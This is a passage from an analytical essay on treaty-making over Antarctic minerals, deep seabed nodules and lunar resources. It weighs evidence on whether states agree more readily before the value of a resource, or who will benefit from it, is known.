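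At a meeting of the National Security Council (1958) in March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim territory at once and keep the Soviets out of any joint administration. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that he had started from the same position but had since concluded that nobody could remove the Soviets without force, and that an American claim would only set off rival ones. He therefore wanted to demilitarise the whole continent. Minerals do not come up in the minutes.

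They also do not appear in the *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which in October 1959 set out the American conditions for signing, including peaceful use, inspection, a freeze on claims and freedom of research. Delegates at the conference spent one entire meeting on nuclear explosions and radioactive waste, according to the *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* by Phleger, who led the American delegation.

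These are all American documents, and other governments may have cared more about resources. But the historian Peter Beck, in *Fifty years on*, reaches much the same conclusion about the powers in general, that they cared more about denying Antarctica to their rivals than about using it militarily. He quotes John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years. Heap thought the parties gained little from the treaty and signed because of what they stood to lose without it.

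The uncertainty that mattered in 1959 was mainly about military threats. Dulles accepted that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for war in the near future, but he worried about the next twenty years or more. He compared the continent to Alaska, which few Americans had thought valuable when the United States bought it. This looks much more like the wish to rule out disasters, which Brennan and Buchanan describe, than like states dividing a prize before they know who will win it.

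The timing also counts against explaining the agreement by ignorance of minerals. In 1948 the United States proposed that it and the claimants govern Antarctica jointly, but only two claimants showed even slight interest. Governments knew no more about the resources in 1948 than in 1959, so ignorance cannot explain why the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. By 1959 the Soviets were on the continent, and scientists had shown that rival governments could work together there. The 1959 terms were also easier to accept, because claimants had to suspend their claims instead of merging them.

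Antarctica also counts against the claim that a clear leader has no interest in a deal. By the late 1950s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States had a basis for claiming 80% of Antarctica and could reach any point on it. Yet the United States proposed the treaty. Its lead in exploration did not enable it to evict a nuclear-armed rival. A lead probably removes the leader's interest in a deal only if it includes the power to exclude others.

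### Wanting rules before a find

In 1969, companies began asking governments about prospecting, and any answer risked a dispute over sovereignty. A claimant that issued a permit would be exercising sovereignty that other states denied, while a state without a claim would be challenging the claimant if it issued a permit for a claimed sector. Interest grew after oil prices jumped in 1973. A Texas company applied in 1975 to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas, but the US government did not issue a permit.

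In the same years, the press reported a rough American estimate of Antarctica's oil and gas. The estimate fed speculation that Antarctica could be an important new source of oil, although the Office of Technology Assessment says it was based on virtually no data and has since been discredited.

The Consultative Parties, the treaty members entitled to take part in decisions, first put minerals on their agenda in 1972. In 1977 they urged everyone to refrain from exploration and exploitation while they worked on rules. They decided in 1981 to negotiate a mining regime "as a matter of urgency", and finished it in June 1988.

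The negotiators hurried partly because they thought agreement was much more likely before a major discovery than after one. Watts (1987) put this most strongly in *Antarctic mineral resources*, writing that a discovery of commercially significant deposits would make negotiations "immeasurably more difficult" (quoted in Rabitz, 2023, *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation*).

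This argument is especially strong for Antarctica because the claimants have already divided most of the continent on the map. Each knows where its sector is, but not whether the sector holds anything valuable. If somebody found a large oil field in the Ross Sea, the discovery would reduce both level uncertainty and distributional uncertainty, because it would show that Antarctica had valuable oil and that the oil lay in the sector New Zealand claims. New Zealand would then have a new reason to insist on its sovereignty, and other countries would have a new reason to deny it.

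Rabitz counts the Antarctic talks as a case of Young's theory, but his evidence is that nobody knew whether the minerals existed or could be extracted profitably, which is uncertainty about the total. He skips the step of explaining how this becomes uncertainty about shares, which happens mainly through the map of claims and doubts about whether those claims would ever count. He also credits Australian leadership and the bundling of several issues for the later success of the Madrid Protocol, so even on his account uncertainty was not the only cause.

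The Consultative Parties had another reason to hurry, because they wanted to finish their own rules before a larger group of states could take over. Malaysia's prime minister had called for a new international agreement on Antarctica, and the UN General Assembly took up the question in 1983. Watts's remark is therefore good evidence of what an informed participant believed, but weaker evidence of what caused the agreement, since nobody has seen how the talks would have gone after a discovery.

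Mining was also less clearly impossible than in 1959. Oil companies were already working in Arctic waters, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought existing technology might be enough to mine a rich gold deposit on the Antarctic Peninsula. The same office's *Summary, Issues, and Options* adds that nobody had yet found a deposit of commercial interest. This is a mild difficulty for the infeasibility claim, because the parties reached agreement when mining was still speculative but no longer technically unrealistic.

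### How the 1988 convention would have regulated mining

The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) would have banned all mining activity except under its own rules. Companies could have prospected without an exploration permit by surveying, taking samples and drilling up to 25 metres deep. To do more than that, they would have needed governments to open an area and then approve a detailed plan.

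A Commission, made up mainly of the Consultative Parties, would have decided by consensus whether to open an area, so any member could have kept it closed by objecting. Each opened area would have had a Regulatory Committee, normally of ten members. Four would have been claimants, including any state that claimed the area, and the other six would have included the United States and the Soviet Union. To approve a plan, the committee would have needed a two-thirds majority overall and a simple majority within each group.

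The environmental conditions were demanding. A project could go ahead only if governments judged, on adequate information, that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate. Operators would be strictly liable for environmental damage, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless, except in cases of armed attack or unforeseeable natural disaster. Companies could not apply to explore until a separate agreement on liability was in force.

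CRAMRA was much vaguer about money. Operators would pay levies, mainly to cover the cost of running the system. The Commission was to use any surplus to promote research, especially by developing countries, while respecting the interests of the states most directly concerned in the area. It had to decide on the surplus by consensus. The negotiators therefore agreed on who would make decisions but postponed most of the argument over who would profit.

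This weakens CRAMRA as evidence that uncertainty over who will benefit makes agreement possible. The talks support the idea that rules are easier to write before a find, but these rules were mostly procedures and vetoes. If somebody had then found oil, governments would have had to bargain over opening the area and dividing the surplus, knowing much better what each stood to gain.

### Why a ban replaced it

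CRAMRA could take effect only if all seven claimants joined, so each could block it. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*, Australia decided in 1989 not to ratify and to seek full environmental protection for the continent instead. France also turned against the convention, other signatories followed, and no state ever ratified it. Rabitz attributes the change in position to concern about the environmental effects of mining.

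In 1991 the parties adopted the Madrid Protocol, which came into force in 1998. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources, except scientific research. During the CRAMRA talks, few Consultative Parties had been willing even to consider a complete ban.

Nobody discovered a valuable deposit between 1988 and 1991, and no state gained a lead in polar mining, so neither of the claims about collapse explains why CRAMRA failed. It failed because governments changed their minds about whether they wanted mining at all. The models of bargaining under uncertainty mostly treat preferences as fixed, so they do little to explain a failure caused by a change in what voters and ministers want.

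Ignorance may still have helped the ban pass. A government gives up very little, as far as it can tell, when it bans mining of deposits that nobody has found. Claimants also kept their claims, and with them any chance of benefiting later. If an oil field had been proved, governments would have had to give up much more to accept the same environmental argument.

### The ban does not expire in 2048

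The mining ban has no end date, though many people believe that it runs out in 2048. Beck recalls a similar mistake in the 1970s and 1980s, when people commonly thought that the Antarctic Treaty itself would expire in 1991 because it allowed for a review conference after thirty years. Even Paul Daniels, who had been a leading American negotiator, wrote that the treaty would last for thirty years.

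Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol contains the conditions for changing the ban:

| Route | When it is open | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amendment | At any time | All Consultative Parties agree and ratify |
| Amendment at a review conference | From January 2048, if any Consultative Party asks for a conference | A majority of parties adopt it, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991; three-quarters of the Consultative Parties then ratify it, including all 26 |
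| Withdrawal from the Protocol | If an amendment adopted at the conference is not in force after three years | Any party may give notice and leave two years later |

The ban also continues until a binding mining regime is in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The parties would therefore have to negotiate something like CRAMRA again before anyone could mine under the Protocol.

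From 2048, states will be able to adopt an amendment without unanimity, but it still cannot enter into force unless all 26 of the original group ratify it, so each of those states keeps a veto. The withdrawal clause matters more for the theory. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it, any party could give notice in 2051 and leave in 2053. A state that had found something valuable could then leave lawfully, but only after most of the others had voted to change the rules. It would also remain bound by the 1959 treaty, including the freeze on claims, unless it left that too.

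In 2023 the parties reaffirmed the mining ban at a meeting in Helsinki, based on a paper that the United States drafted and 23 other governments sponsored. The Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that the paper plays down the historical reasons why states may eventually be able to abandon the ban. The reaffirmation is encouraging, but it required little sacrifice from the governments while they had no proved deposit to give up.

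The ban does not keep states ignorant of Antarctica's resources, either. It permits scientific research, and according to the note in *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, some geological research uses almost the same methods as prospecting. Research was supposed to differ in that states gave notice of it and made the results freely available, but it could still arouse suspicion. In the 1980s, as the National Academies reported, a critic questioned whether Japanese and American seismic surveys respected the policy of voluntary restraint.

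Russian surveys have since revived the dispute. In May 2024 British newspapers reported that Russian ships had found signs of about 511 billion barrels of oil in and around the Weddell Sea, where British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. Russia says its work is scientific. Seismic data can suggest where oil might be, but only drilling can prove a deposit, and the American estimate of the 1970s shows that a headline figure can go far beyond the evidence.

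The revealed-value claim therefore cannot yet be tested in Antarctica. The mining ban has been in force since 1998, but no government has had to leave a proved, profitable deposit in the ground. To test the claim, someone would have to find a profitable deposit in a known sector while the ban was still in force.

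## What happened to the seabed regime when mining looked close?

The deep seabed is a better test than Antarctica because its expected value rose, fell and rose again while mostly the same states bargained over the same nodules. If states agree only while exploitation looks remote, they should have agreed easily in the late 1960s and again in the early 1990s, and quarrelled in between, which is roughly what happened. But twice in the same negotiation they also reached agreement when they had a good idea of who would gain, and the United States rejected the outcome in 1982, when mining was starting to look less profitable.

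### Principles before terms

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Enthusiasts at the time put the value of its minerals at hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), governments reopened the law of the sea, which they had last written down in 1958, because they wanted to govern these resources.

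Governments agreed on generalities fairly quickly. *Reading the Waves* recounts that in December 1969 the General Assembly declared a moratorium on exploiting the seabed until there was a regime for it, although the United States voted against. A year later the Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles without a dissenting vote. It barred states from claiming the seabed and required them to share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

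*Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985) collects papers by several of the negotiators. One of them, Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, recalled a prevailing view that nobody needed to define "common heritage" precisely. This vagueness made the declaration easy to support, since it contained no royalty rates or voting rules. Even so, countries that mined the same metals on land could already be identified as likely losers. The declaration asked states to limit the harm that seabed mining might do to raw material prices, which mattered most to those countries.

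### By 1978 each side knew whether it would pay

In 1974 the British politician Evan Luard predicted that companies would probably be mining nodules within "a few years" (quoted in DSM Observer, *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model*, 2020). Only a few industrial states had companies with the technology, and most of those companies had joined one of four international consortia. The conference that had opened in 1973 now had to turn the principles into specific terms.

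Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group that negotiated what miners would pay. According to his report in the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978), some delegates thought it pointless to set detailed charges for an industry that did not exist. They pointed to the huge cost overruns on the Alaska pipeline and in the North Sea. The group decided to try anyway. Delegations proposed formulas that were hard to compare, so Koh calculated how much each would earn the Authority from a single mine over twenty years.

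| Proposal | Main terms | Payments over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 10% of sales, plus 50% and later 60% of net proceeds | $1,600 million |
| Norway, with profit sharing | 3% and later 5% of sales, plus 50% and later 80% of half the net proceeds | $1,050 million |
| Norway, sales only | 8% and later 16% of sales | $728 million |
| Soviet Union | 7.5% of sales | $390 million |
| United States | 2% of sales, plus 30% to 75% of a fifth of net proceeds | $335 million |
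| Japan | 0.75% of sales, plus 25% and later 50% of a fifth of net proceeds | $240 million |
| European Economic Community | 0.75% of sales, plus 10% to 58% of a fifth of net proceeds | $151 million |

Net proceeds are roughly the miner's profit, and the figures assume normal profits where the payment depends on them. India asked for more than ten times as much as the European Economic Community offered. The states whose companies hoped to mine made the low bids, and a developing country that expected to receive money made the highest. Delegates would be unlikely to have divided this way if they could not tell whether they would be paying or receiving. There was still plenty of uncertainty in 1978, mostly about how much a mine would earn.

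### A cost model that both sides accepted

Koh's group needed common assumptions before it could discuss any of these formulas. All the delegates agreed that the best study so far was a computer model of a nodule mine, built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, describes how it worked. The user entered details such as the site's depth, its distance to port and the metal content of the nodules. The model then calculated what pumps, pipes and ships the mine would need, what they would cost, and the project's annual cash flow.

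In the standard case, a company would recover three million tons of nodules a year. It would spend about $560 million before it sold any metal, then $100 million a year to bring in annual revenue of $258 million. The internal rate of return was 18%, so the project would break even if investors required 18% a year on their money. The revenue implies prices of $2 a pound for nickel, $0.71 for copper and $4 for cobalt.

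The return was very sensitive to these assumptions. It would fall to about 13% if nickel were 25% cheaper, and to 11% if the combined nickel and copper content of the nodules were 2% instead of 2.8%. Some delegates raised the serious objection that newer studies put that content at 2.4%. Others could answer that metal prices were depressed in 1978 and might recover.

Both sides had reasons to trust the model. The MIT team had developed more than three-quarters of the cost estimates independently of the mining consortia, so developing countries did not have to rely on the companies' figures. The consortia, banks and American government agencies had reviewed earlier drafts, which made it harder for industrial states to call the figures naive. The team also published nearly 200 starting values, and anyone who disagreed with one could change it and run the model again.

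India's proposed entry fee shows how the model could change both sides' positions. India wanted each miner to pay $60 million on signing a contract, and the industrial countries opposed any such fee. In MIT's standard case, investors who required 16% a year would have come out $36 million ahead in present value without the fee. Paying $60 million at the start, ignoring tax relief, would have left them $24 million short. Investors who required only 12% would have been $145 million ahead without the fee and $85 million ahead with it. The model could therefore show India that its fee might stop some companies from mining, and show the United States that a mine could afford to pay something. The two sides compromised after studying the model, according to LitCharts' *law of the sea conference*, part of a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*.

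*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius 1982) argues that an independent, credible model lets adversaries be "convinced" to leave an entrenched position without "conceding" to their opponents. The final convention charged miners $1 million a year instead of $60 million at once. A miner could then choose to pay 5% of sales for ten years and 12% afterwards, or a lower percentage plus a share of profits. On Koh's assumptions, the first option comes to about $440 million over twenty years, much closer to the American proposal than to India's.

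This is fairly good evidence against a strict reading of the unknown-winner claim. States settled the payments while knowing who would make them, and more information helped. It does not contradict the bargaining models, because in those models information does harm mainly when it reveals how the gains will be shared. Delegates learned about the size of the gains from the MIT study, but almost nothing new about who would get them.

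Sebenius argues in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* that agreement was possible because the parties differed in their expectations and their attitudes to time and risk. For example, a delegation that expects very high profits will value a large share of them, and a miner who doubts they will ever appear expects to give up little by promising that share. The option that combined a charge on sales with a share of profits allowed this trade.

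A model could not determine what return a miner deserved. Pal (1979) noted in *Financial Arrangements* that some delegates considered the question technical, with a neutral answer, while others considered it political. Sebenius warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash, and the United States soon raised objections based on such values.

### Why the United States refused Part XI

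Part XI of the 1982 convention governs the deep seabed. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would give it one and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. The company also had to be willing to sell its technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms. A production ceiling protected countries that mined the same metals on land. An Assembly in which each state had one vote set policy, and a later review conference could change the rules even for states that voted against them.

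In January 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States accepted most of the draft convention but not its rules for seabed mining. James Malone, his representative at the conference, explained the objections in a paper that Buderi and Caron include. He thought that the production ceiling and the charges would discourage mining, and that the Enterprise might gain a monopoly. His main complaint was that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council that would approve contracts, even though it would probably be one of the largest contributors to the Authority, and perhaps the largest investor and consumer. That April, 130 states voted for the convention and the United States voted against it.

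Malone knew which side of the bargain his country would be on, as the unknown-winner claim would predict for a state that refused. But American officials had known this for years. The administration was withdrawing from compromises based on proposals that Henry Kissinger had made as Secretary of State in 1976. In August 1980 the American ambassador to the conference was still almost certain that the text would be ready to sign the following year. By 1982 the likely winners from seabed mining had not changed, but the United States had elected a government with very different views about markets and international organisations.

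The timing also fits the revealed-value claim badly. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982) estimated that a mine the same size as MIT's, producing the same three metals, would require almost $1.5 billion of investment in 1980 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the increase from $560 million. Rabitz notes that many governments still thought mining was close, and they may have been bargaining over hopes that the engineers had begun to give up. Still, the news about nodules shortly before the American refusal was mostly bad, whereas we would expect good news if revealed value had driven the refusal.

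The clear-leader claim fits the evidence somewhat better, because only states with mining companies had much reason to act alone. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign. But France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed, although they all had seabed mining programmes. Broadus and Hoagland describe how governments and companies later manoeuvred for mine sites both inside and outside the convention. India, which had demanded the highest payments in 1978, registered a site of its own in 1987. So the division between payers and receivers was less permanent than it had looked, although India could hardly have counted on that when it made its proposal.

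### Dividing the coasts with the winners in plain sight

The same convention gave each coastal state the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and the minerals of its continental shelf where the shelf extends further. Anyone could see from a map that Canada and Australia would get enormous zones and Bolivia would get nothing. The resources were also known to exist, since fleets were already fishing these waters and oil companies were working in the North Sea. States nevertheless reached consensus on the coastal rules well before the dispute over Part XI reached a crisis.

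They managed this through a package deal, in which each group accepted losses on one subject in return for gains on another. The naval powers accepted wide coastal zones and received guaranteed passage through straits and freedom to navigate in the zones. Landlocked states got a right of transit to the sea and a limited claim to surplus fish. Coastal states agreed to contribute a small percentage of what they produced from the shelf beyond 200 miles. Developing countries as a group got Part XI. Governments had to accept the convention as a whole, without reservations, so none could keep the gains and reject the concessions. This resembles the side payments in models of pollution treaties, except that states compensated one another mostly with rights.

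Alan Beesley, a Canadian delegate, later reported in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* that his government thought the conference "a smashing success". That is understandable, because Canada had a very long coast and the production ceiling protected its nickel mining on land.

The coastal rules show that states can agree when the winners are obvious, but they were an easier case than the nodules. Many coastal states had already claimed wide zones and could patrol them, so the treaty largely confirmed what they were taking anyway. The coasts are therefore an imperfect example of a frontier that no state yet controls. The coastal rules also had more winners, since most states at the conference had a coast but only a handful could mine the deep ocean.

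The package held only as long as governments believed that they could not accept some parts and reject others. In Buderi's view, the Reagan administration thought it could get the treaty's benefits without its burdens. It treated the rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has signed the treaty, and in 1983 it proclaimed a 200-mile zone of its own. It did not accept Part XI, which had been part of the exchange for those rules.

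### What the 1994 agreement gave up

By the early 1990s the prospect of mining had receded. Nickel averaged a little under $3 a pound in 1994, which after inflation was more than a third below the $2 that MIT had assumed in 1978. In MIT's model, a fall of just 25% was enough to hurt the return. The convention was also about to come into force with hardly any industrial states as members, which would have left the Authority without its main contributors or the companies it was supposed to regulate.

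The 1994 Implementation Agreement met nearly all of the American objections. It dropped the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty of member states to finance the Enterprise. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Council if it joined, and allowed small groups of states with a special interest, including the main investors, to block decisions there. It also ended the power of a review conference to impose new rules on unwilling members. It kept the principle of common heritage and the reserved sites.

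The Agreement dropped the payment terms that delegates had worked out with the help of the MIT model. It replaced them with general principles, such as that payments should be fair to both sides and similar to those for mining on land, and left the Authority to set the rates later. This made agreement easier, much as the vagueness of 1970 had.

Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within a few years. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

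The sequence supports the weaker form of the infeasibility claim. States agreed on principles when mining was remote, fought over terms when it seemed near, and settled when it seemed remote again. But this is only one case, and other things changed at the same time. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and many developing countries had become friendlier to markets, a change mentioned in the preamble to the Agreement. Renewed ignorance about who would gain did not bring the two sides together either, since the states with the companies and the money were largely the same as in 1982. Those states got most of what they wanted because the other governments no longer had much reason to hold out for royalties.

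### Licences outside the Authority

The Authority issued its first fifteen-year exploration licences in 2001. Clingendael's *The Geopolitical and Environmental Risks of Deep-Sea Mining in the Indian Ocean* (2025) lists China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea among the main participants, and notes that nobody had begun full-scale commercial mining. Interest has revived because nodules contain nickel and cobalt, which governments now class as critical minerals.

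The Authority still has no rules for exploitation. Its members were negotiating them in March 2026, with some countries and companies ready to start mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). They have had to reopen negotiations over payments, and this time they have no single model that everybody accepts. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compares African, Chinese, German and MIT models. The African model used a cobalt price nearly 30% above the next highest, apparently because of a recent spike, while the Chinese one supported a royalty of no more than 2%. Better information seems to help mainly when the parties share it, and here each side brought figures that suited its own position.

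Other members would rather not mine at all. Rabitz reports that France and several other states have called for a moratorium. *Reading the Waves* reports that about 82% of the governments and state agencies voting in the International Union for Conservation of Nature supported one in 2021. The 1969 moratorium was meant to stop the leading states from mining before there were rules for sharing the proceeds. Supporters of a moratorium today mostly want to protect the seabed from mining, much as Australia and France wanted to protect Antarctica when they turned against its minerals convention.

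A 1980 American law lets companies apply to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for a licence to explore the international seabed and then for a permit to mine it. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* defends the official American position that other states cannot use a treaty to take away the rights of a country that did not join it. Opponents such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, see the licences as a way around the United Nations system's protections.

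In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was planning to apply to the Authority in June for the first commercial mining licence, TerraDaily reported. It applied to the American government instead. NOAA has since certified its exploration application, and in September 2026 conservation groups sued, alleging that the agency had not released the documents for public review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on both its licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). At least one other firm, Deep Sea Minerals, has passed an early stage of review (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*,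 2026). The exploration leases that the United States awarded in November 2026 do not challenge the Authority, because they cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

These events give some support to the revealed-value claim. As interest in the minerals grew, a company that had been preparing to apply to the Authority bypassed it, and the members have struggled to finish their rules. But the agreement has not collapsed. The Authority had 169 members in 2025, and the country now licensing mining outside it never joined. No one has yet shown that nodules can be mined at a profit. The real test will come if someone does and member states have to choose between the Authority's terms and the American ones.

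The evidence for the clear-leader claim is weaker. The United States does not clearly lead in seabed mining, since several other countries have held exploration licences for years and the most prominent applicant for an American permit is a Canadian company. Unlike those countries, the United States is not bound by the convention, because it refused to join when mining last looked close.

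## Did the space treaties depend on not knowing who would lead?

Unlike seabed mining, lunar exploration has had a clear leader. The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing to land people on the Moon when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. The Americans landed in July 1969, and governments negotiated the Moon Agreement over the following decade, when everyone knew who had won. The Outer Space Treaty now has more than 110 parties, while the Moon Agreement has fewer than 20. We would expect this pattern if states agree only while the leader is unknown, but the Moon Agreement also required much more of states.

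### An open race in 1966

American officials in the mid-1960s could not count on reaching the Moon first. A policy paper apparently written in early 1964, and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, refers to American "present inferiority in space boosters" and treats an American first landing as only a possibility. In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American probe followed a few months later.

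According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, lawyers at the State Department and the United Nations worried that astronauts might land on the Moon before governments had agreed to ban territorial claims. President Johnson (1966) proposed a treaty in May under which no country could claim sovereignty over the Moon. His ambassador to the United Nations, Goldberg (1966), submitted a draft in June and wrote in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* that progress in space was too fast to allow delay.

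The Americans wanted a rule before anyone landed, but that does not prove that they feared losing. A State Department position paper objected that territorial claims would spread earthly conflicts into space and restrict access and research, which would be true whoever made the claims. An article in The Space Review argues that Johnson offered to renounce claims because he might lose the race, and that Soviet leaders accepted because they had begun to fear the same after the death of Sergei Korolev, their chief rocket designer. This is plausible, but the article is weak evidence for what the Soviet government believed, because it attributes the Soviet fear to Nikita Khrushchev, who had lost power fifteen months before Korolev died in January 1966.

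Both governments had also accepted the ban years earlier. A General Assembly resolution of December 1961 declared that states could not appropriate celestial bodies, and the Assembly repeated the principle unanimously in 1963. The Soviet Union was ahead in 1961, having put the first person in orbit that April. Its leaders may still have doubted that they would reach the Moon first, but a fear of losing that arose only in 1966 cannot explain a position they had held for five years.

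### Weapons, prestige and cost

Both drafts of 1966 banned territorial claims, so the delegates argued about other things. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to other countries' installations on the Moon, while the Soviet Union would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party offer the same facilities to all. The United States already had tracking agreements with Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, so both sides knew who would gain from equal access. The Soviets eventually dropped the demand, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

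Military security dominated the Senate hearings that began in March 1967. Senators asked whether the Soviets would gain access to American reconnaissance satellites, and whether the United States could inspect a Soviet Moon base or detect nuclear weapons in orbit. Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance conceded that the Soviets could hide a few nuclear weapons in orbit, but said so few would not be a serious threat. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised more work on satellite reconnaissance and anti-satellite weapons.

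*The Province of All Mankind* reports only one question about who would benefit from the treaty. It came from Senator J. W. Fulbright, who suspected that developing countries expected free use of American communications satellites. The book does not mention any senator asking what the United States would give up by being unable to claim the Moon if it landed first. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

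Prestige mattered too. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War, and no senator wanted to be seen voting for bombs in space. The evidence that cost mattered is weaker. A State Department paper from Johnson's later years, summarised by the Office of the Historian, found "no compelling reasons" to pursue new space goals at the pace of the Moon race. But that paper was about what to do after a landing, and banning territorial claims did not reduce the cost of the landing itself.

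The main American motive for the treaty was probably to keep weapons out of space. When Johnson presented the finished treaty, he listed its bans on weapons of mass destruction, military bases and weapons tests. Some critics replied that neither side had wanted to do these things. The Chicago Tribune saw "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon.

Uncertainty about the race may still have helped, because neither superpower had to renounce territory that it was sure of reaching first. But this uncertainty existed only between the two of them. Countries without rockets knew that they would not be first, and they bargained accordingly. Brazil succeeded in moving from the preamble to the first article the promise that space activities would benefit all countries. The United Arab Republic proposed that the space powers commit to providing facilities to all other countries. President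 William Tubman of Liberia wanted to halt exploration for up to ten years. These countries got the promise of benefits, but the treaty did not define the benefits or require anyone to pay for them.

### What the Moon Agreement said about resources

The United States was cautious after winning the race to the Moon. NASA legally declared that the flag its astronauts planted was not a claim to territory. The agency had also considered a United Nations flag, but members of Congress objected that Americans had taken the risks and paid for the mission.

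In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty for the Moon. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Soviet draft barred states, organisations and individuals from owning, selling or leasing any part of the surface or subsoil. Having lost the race to the Moon, the Soviet Union had good reason to seek rules that would restrain the United States. But the United States engaged with the proposal, offering amendments and eventually a draft of its own.

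The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote in December 1979. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and the agreement applies the same rules to the solar system's other celestial bodies. Nobody may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place", a phrase that left room to argue that a company could own ore after extracting it. Missions may use minerals for their own support.

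The parties promised to set up a regime later that would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration. The agreement does not say how to weigh needs against efforts. A country that paid for exploration could therefore expect anything from a small share of the proceeds to most of them.

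### Why the launching states stayed out

The best-organised American opponents were the L-5 Society, enthusiasts who wanted to settle space. They hired a lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, who told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States should not ratify before finding out what "common heritage" required. He asked what company would invest billions of dollars in a mine before governments had agreed on the rules for it.

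Alexander Haig, then president of United Technologies, complained that developing countries meant to gain control of raw materials and a right to the technology for exploiting them. His fears had some basis, since the seabed negotiators were drafting such rules at the time. By December a third of the committee had pledged in writing to oppose the agreement. The Reagan administration then rejected it, and no president has sent it to the Senate for approval.

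American leadership explains only part of this. If that leadership had been the main obstacle, the countries behind the United States should have joined to restrain it. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the 1971 draft and lost the race, never signed. Neither did China, and France signed without ratifying. Yan (2023), in *Launching a Legal Regime*, counts Australia as the only party able to operate in space.

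Senators Jacob Javits and Frank Church opposed the Moon Agreement because they thought it would favour the Soviet Union. They argued that a state programme could exploit resources in the name of science, while American companies would be afraid to invest. They would have had little reason to worry about this if they had been confident of a lasting American lead.

The dispute over redistribution fits the facts better. The launching states did not know which of them would mine the Moon first, but each could expect to pay rather than receive. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the ability to launch rockets was a predictable basis for a permanent coalition.

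Redistribution does not fully explain the agreement's low membership either, because most developing countries also stayed out. They risked little by joining, but could expect little benefit while no member was able to mine.

The Moon Agreement's failure counts against the idea that governments will accept rules as long as exploitation is still far off. Nobody could mine the Moon in 1979, and The New York Times argued that sound rules would be far easier to write then than once powerful nations could exploit it. Governments agreed easily on a text, but they balked at binding themselves to a sharing regime whose terms they did not know.

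### A ban that the leader could afford

The Outer Space Treaty is harder to reconcile with the clear-leader claim, because its ban on claiming territory has lasted through more than half a century of American leadership.

| Year | State of the race | What the leading states did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1961 | The Soviet Union leads in crewed flight | Both superpowers back a UN resolution against appropriating celestial bodies |
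| 1967 | Either superpower could land first | Both sign a binding ban |
| 1969 | The United States lands people on the Moon | It plants a flag and disclaims any territory |
| 1979 | The United States is still the only country to have done so | It accepts the text of the Moon Agreement but never joins |
| 2015 | The United States still leads, with China advancing | It keeps the ban but lets its citizens own what they extract |

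Any party can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, but none has. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025) describes the space treaties as the only rules that spacefaring nations universally and consistently observe. This is evidence of durability, because governments have broken or abandoned other agreements when they had less to gain than ownership of a celestial body.

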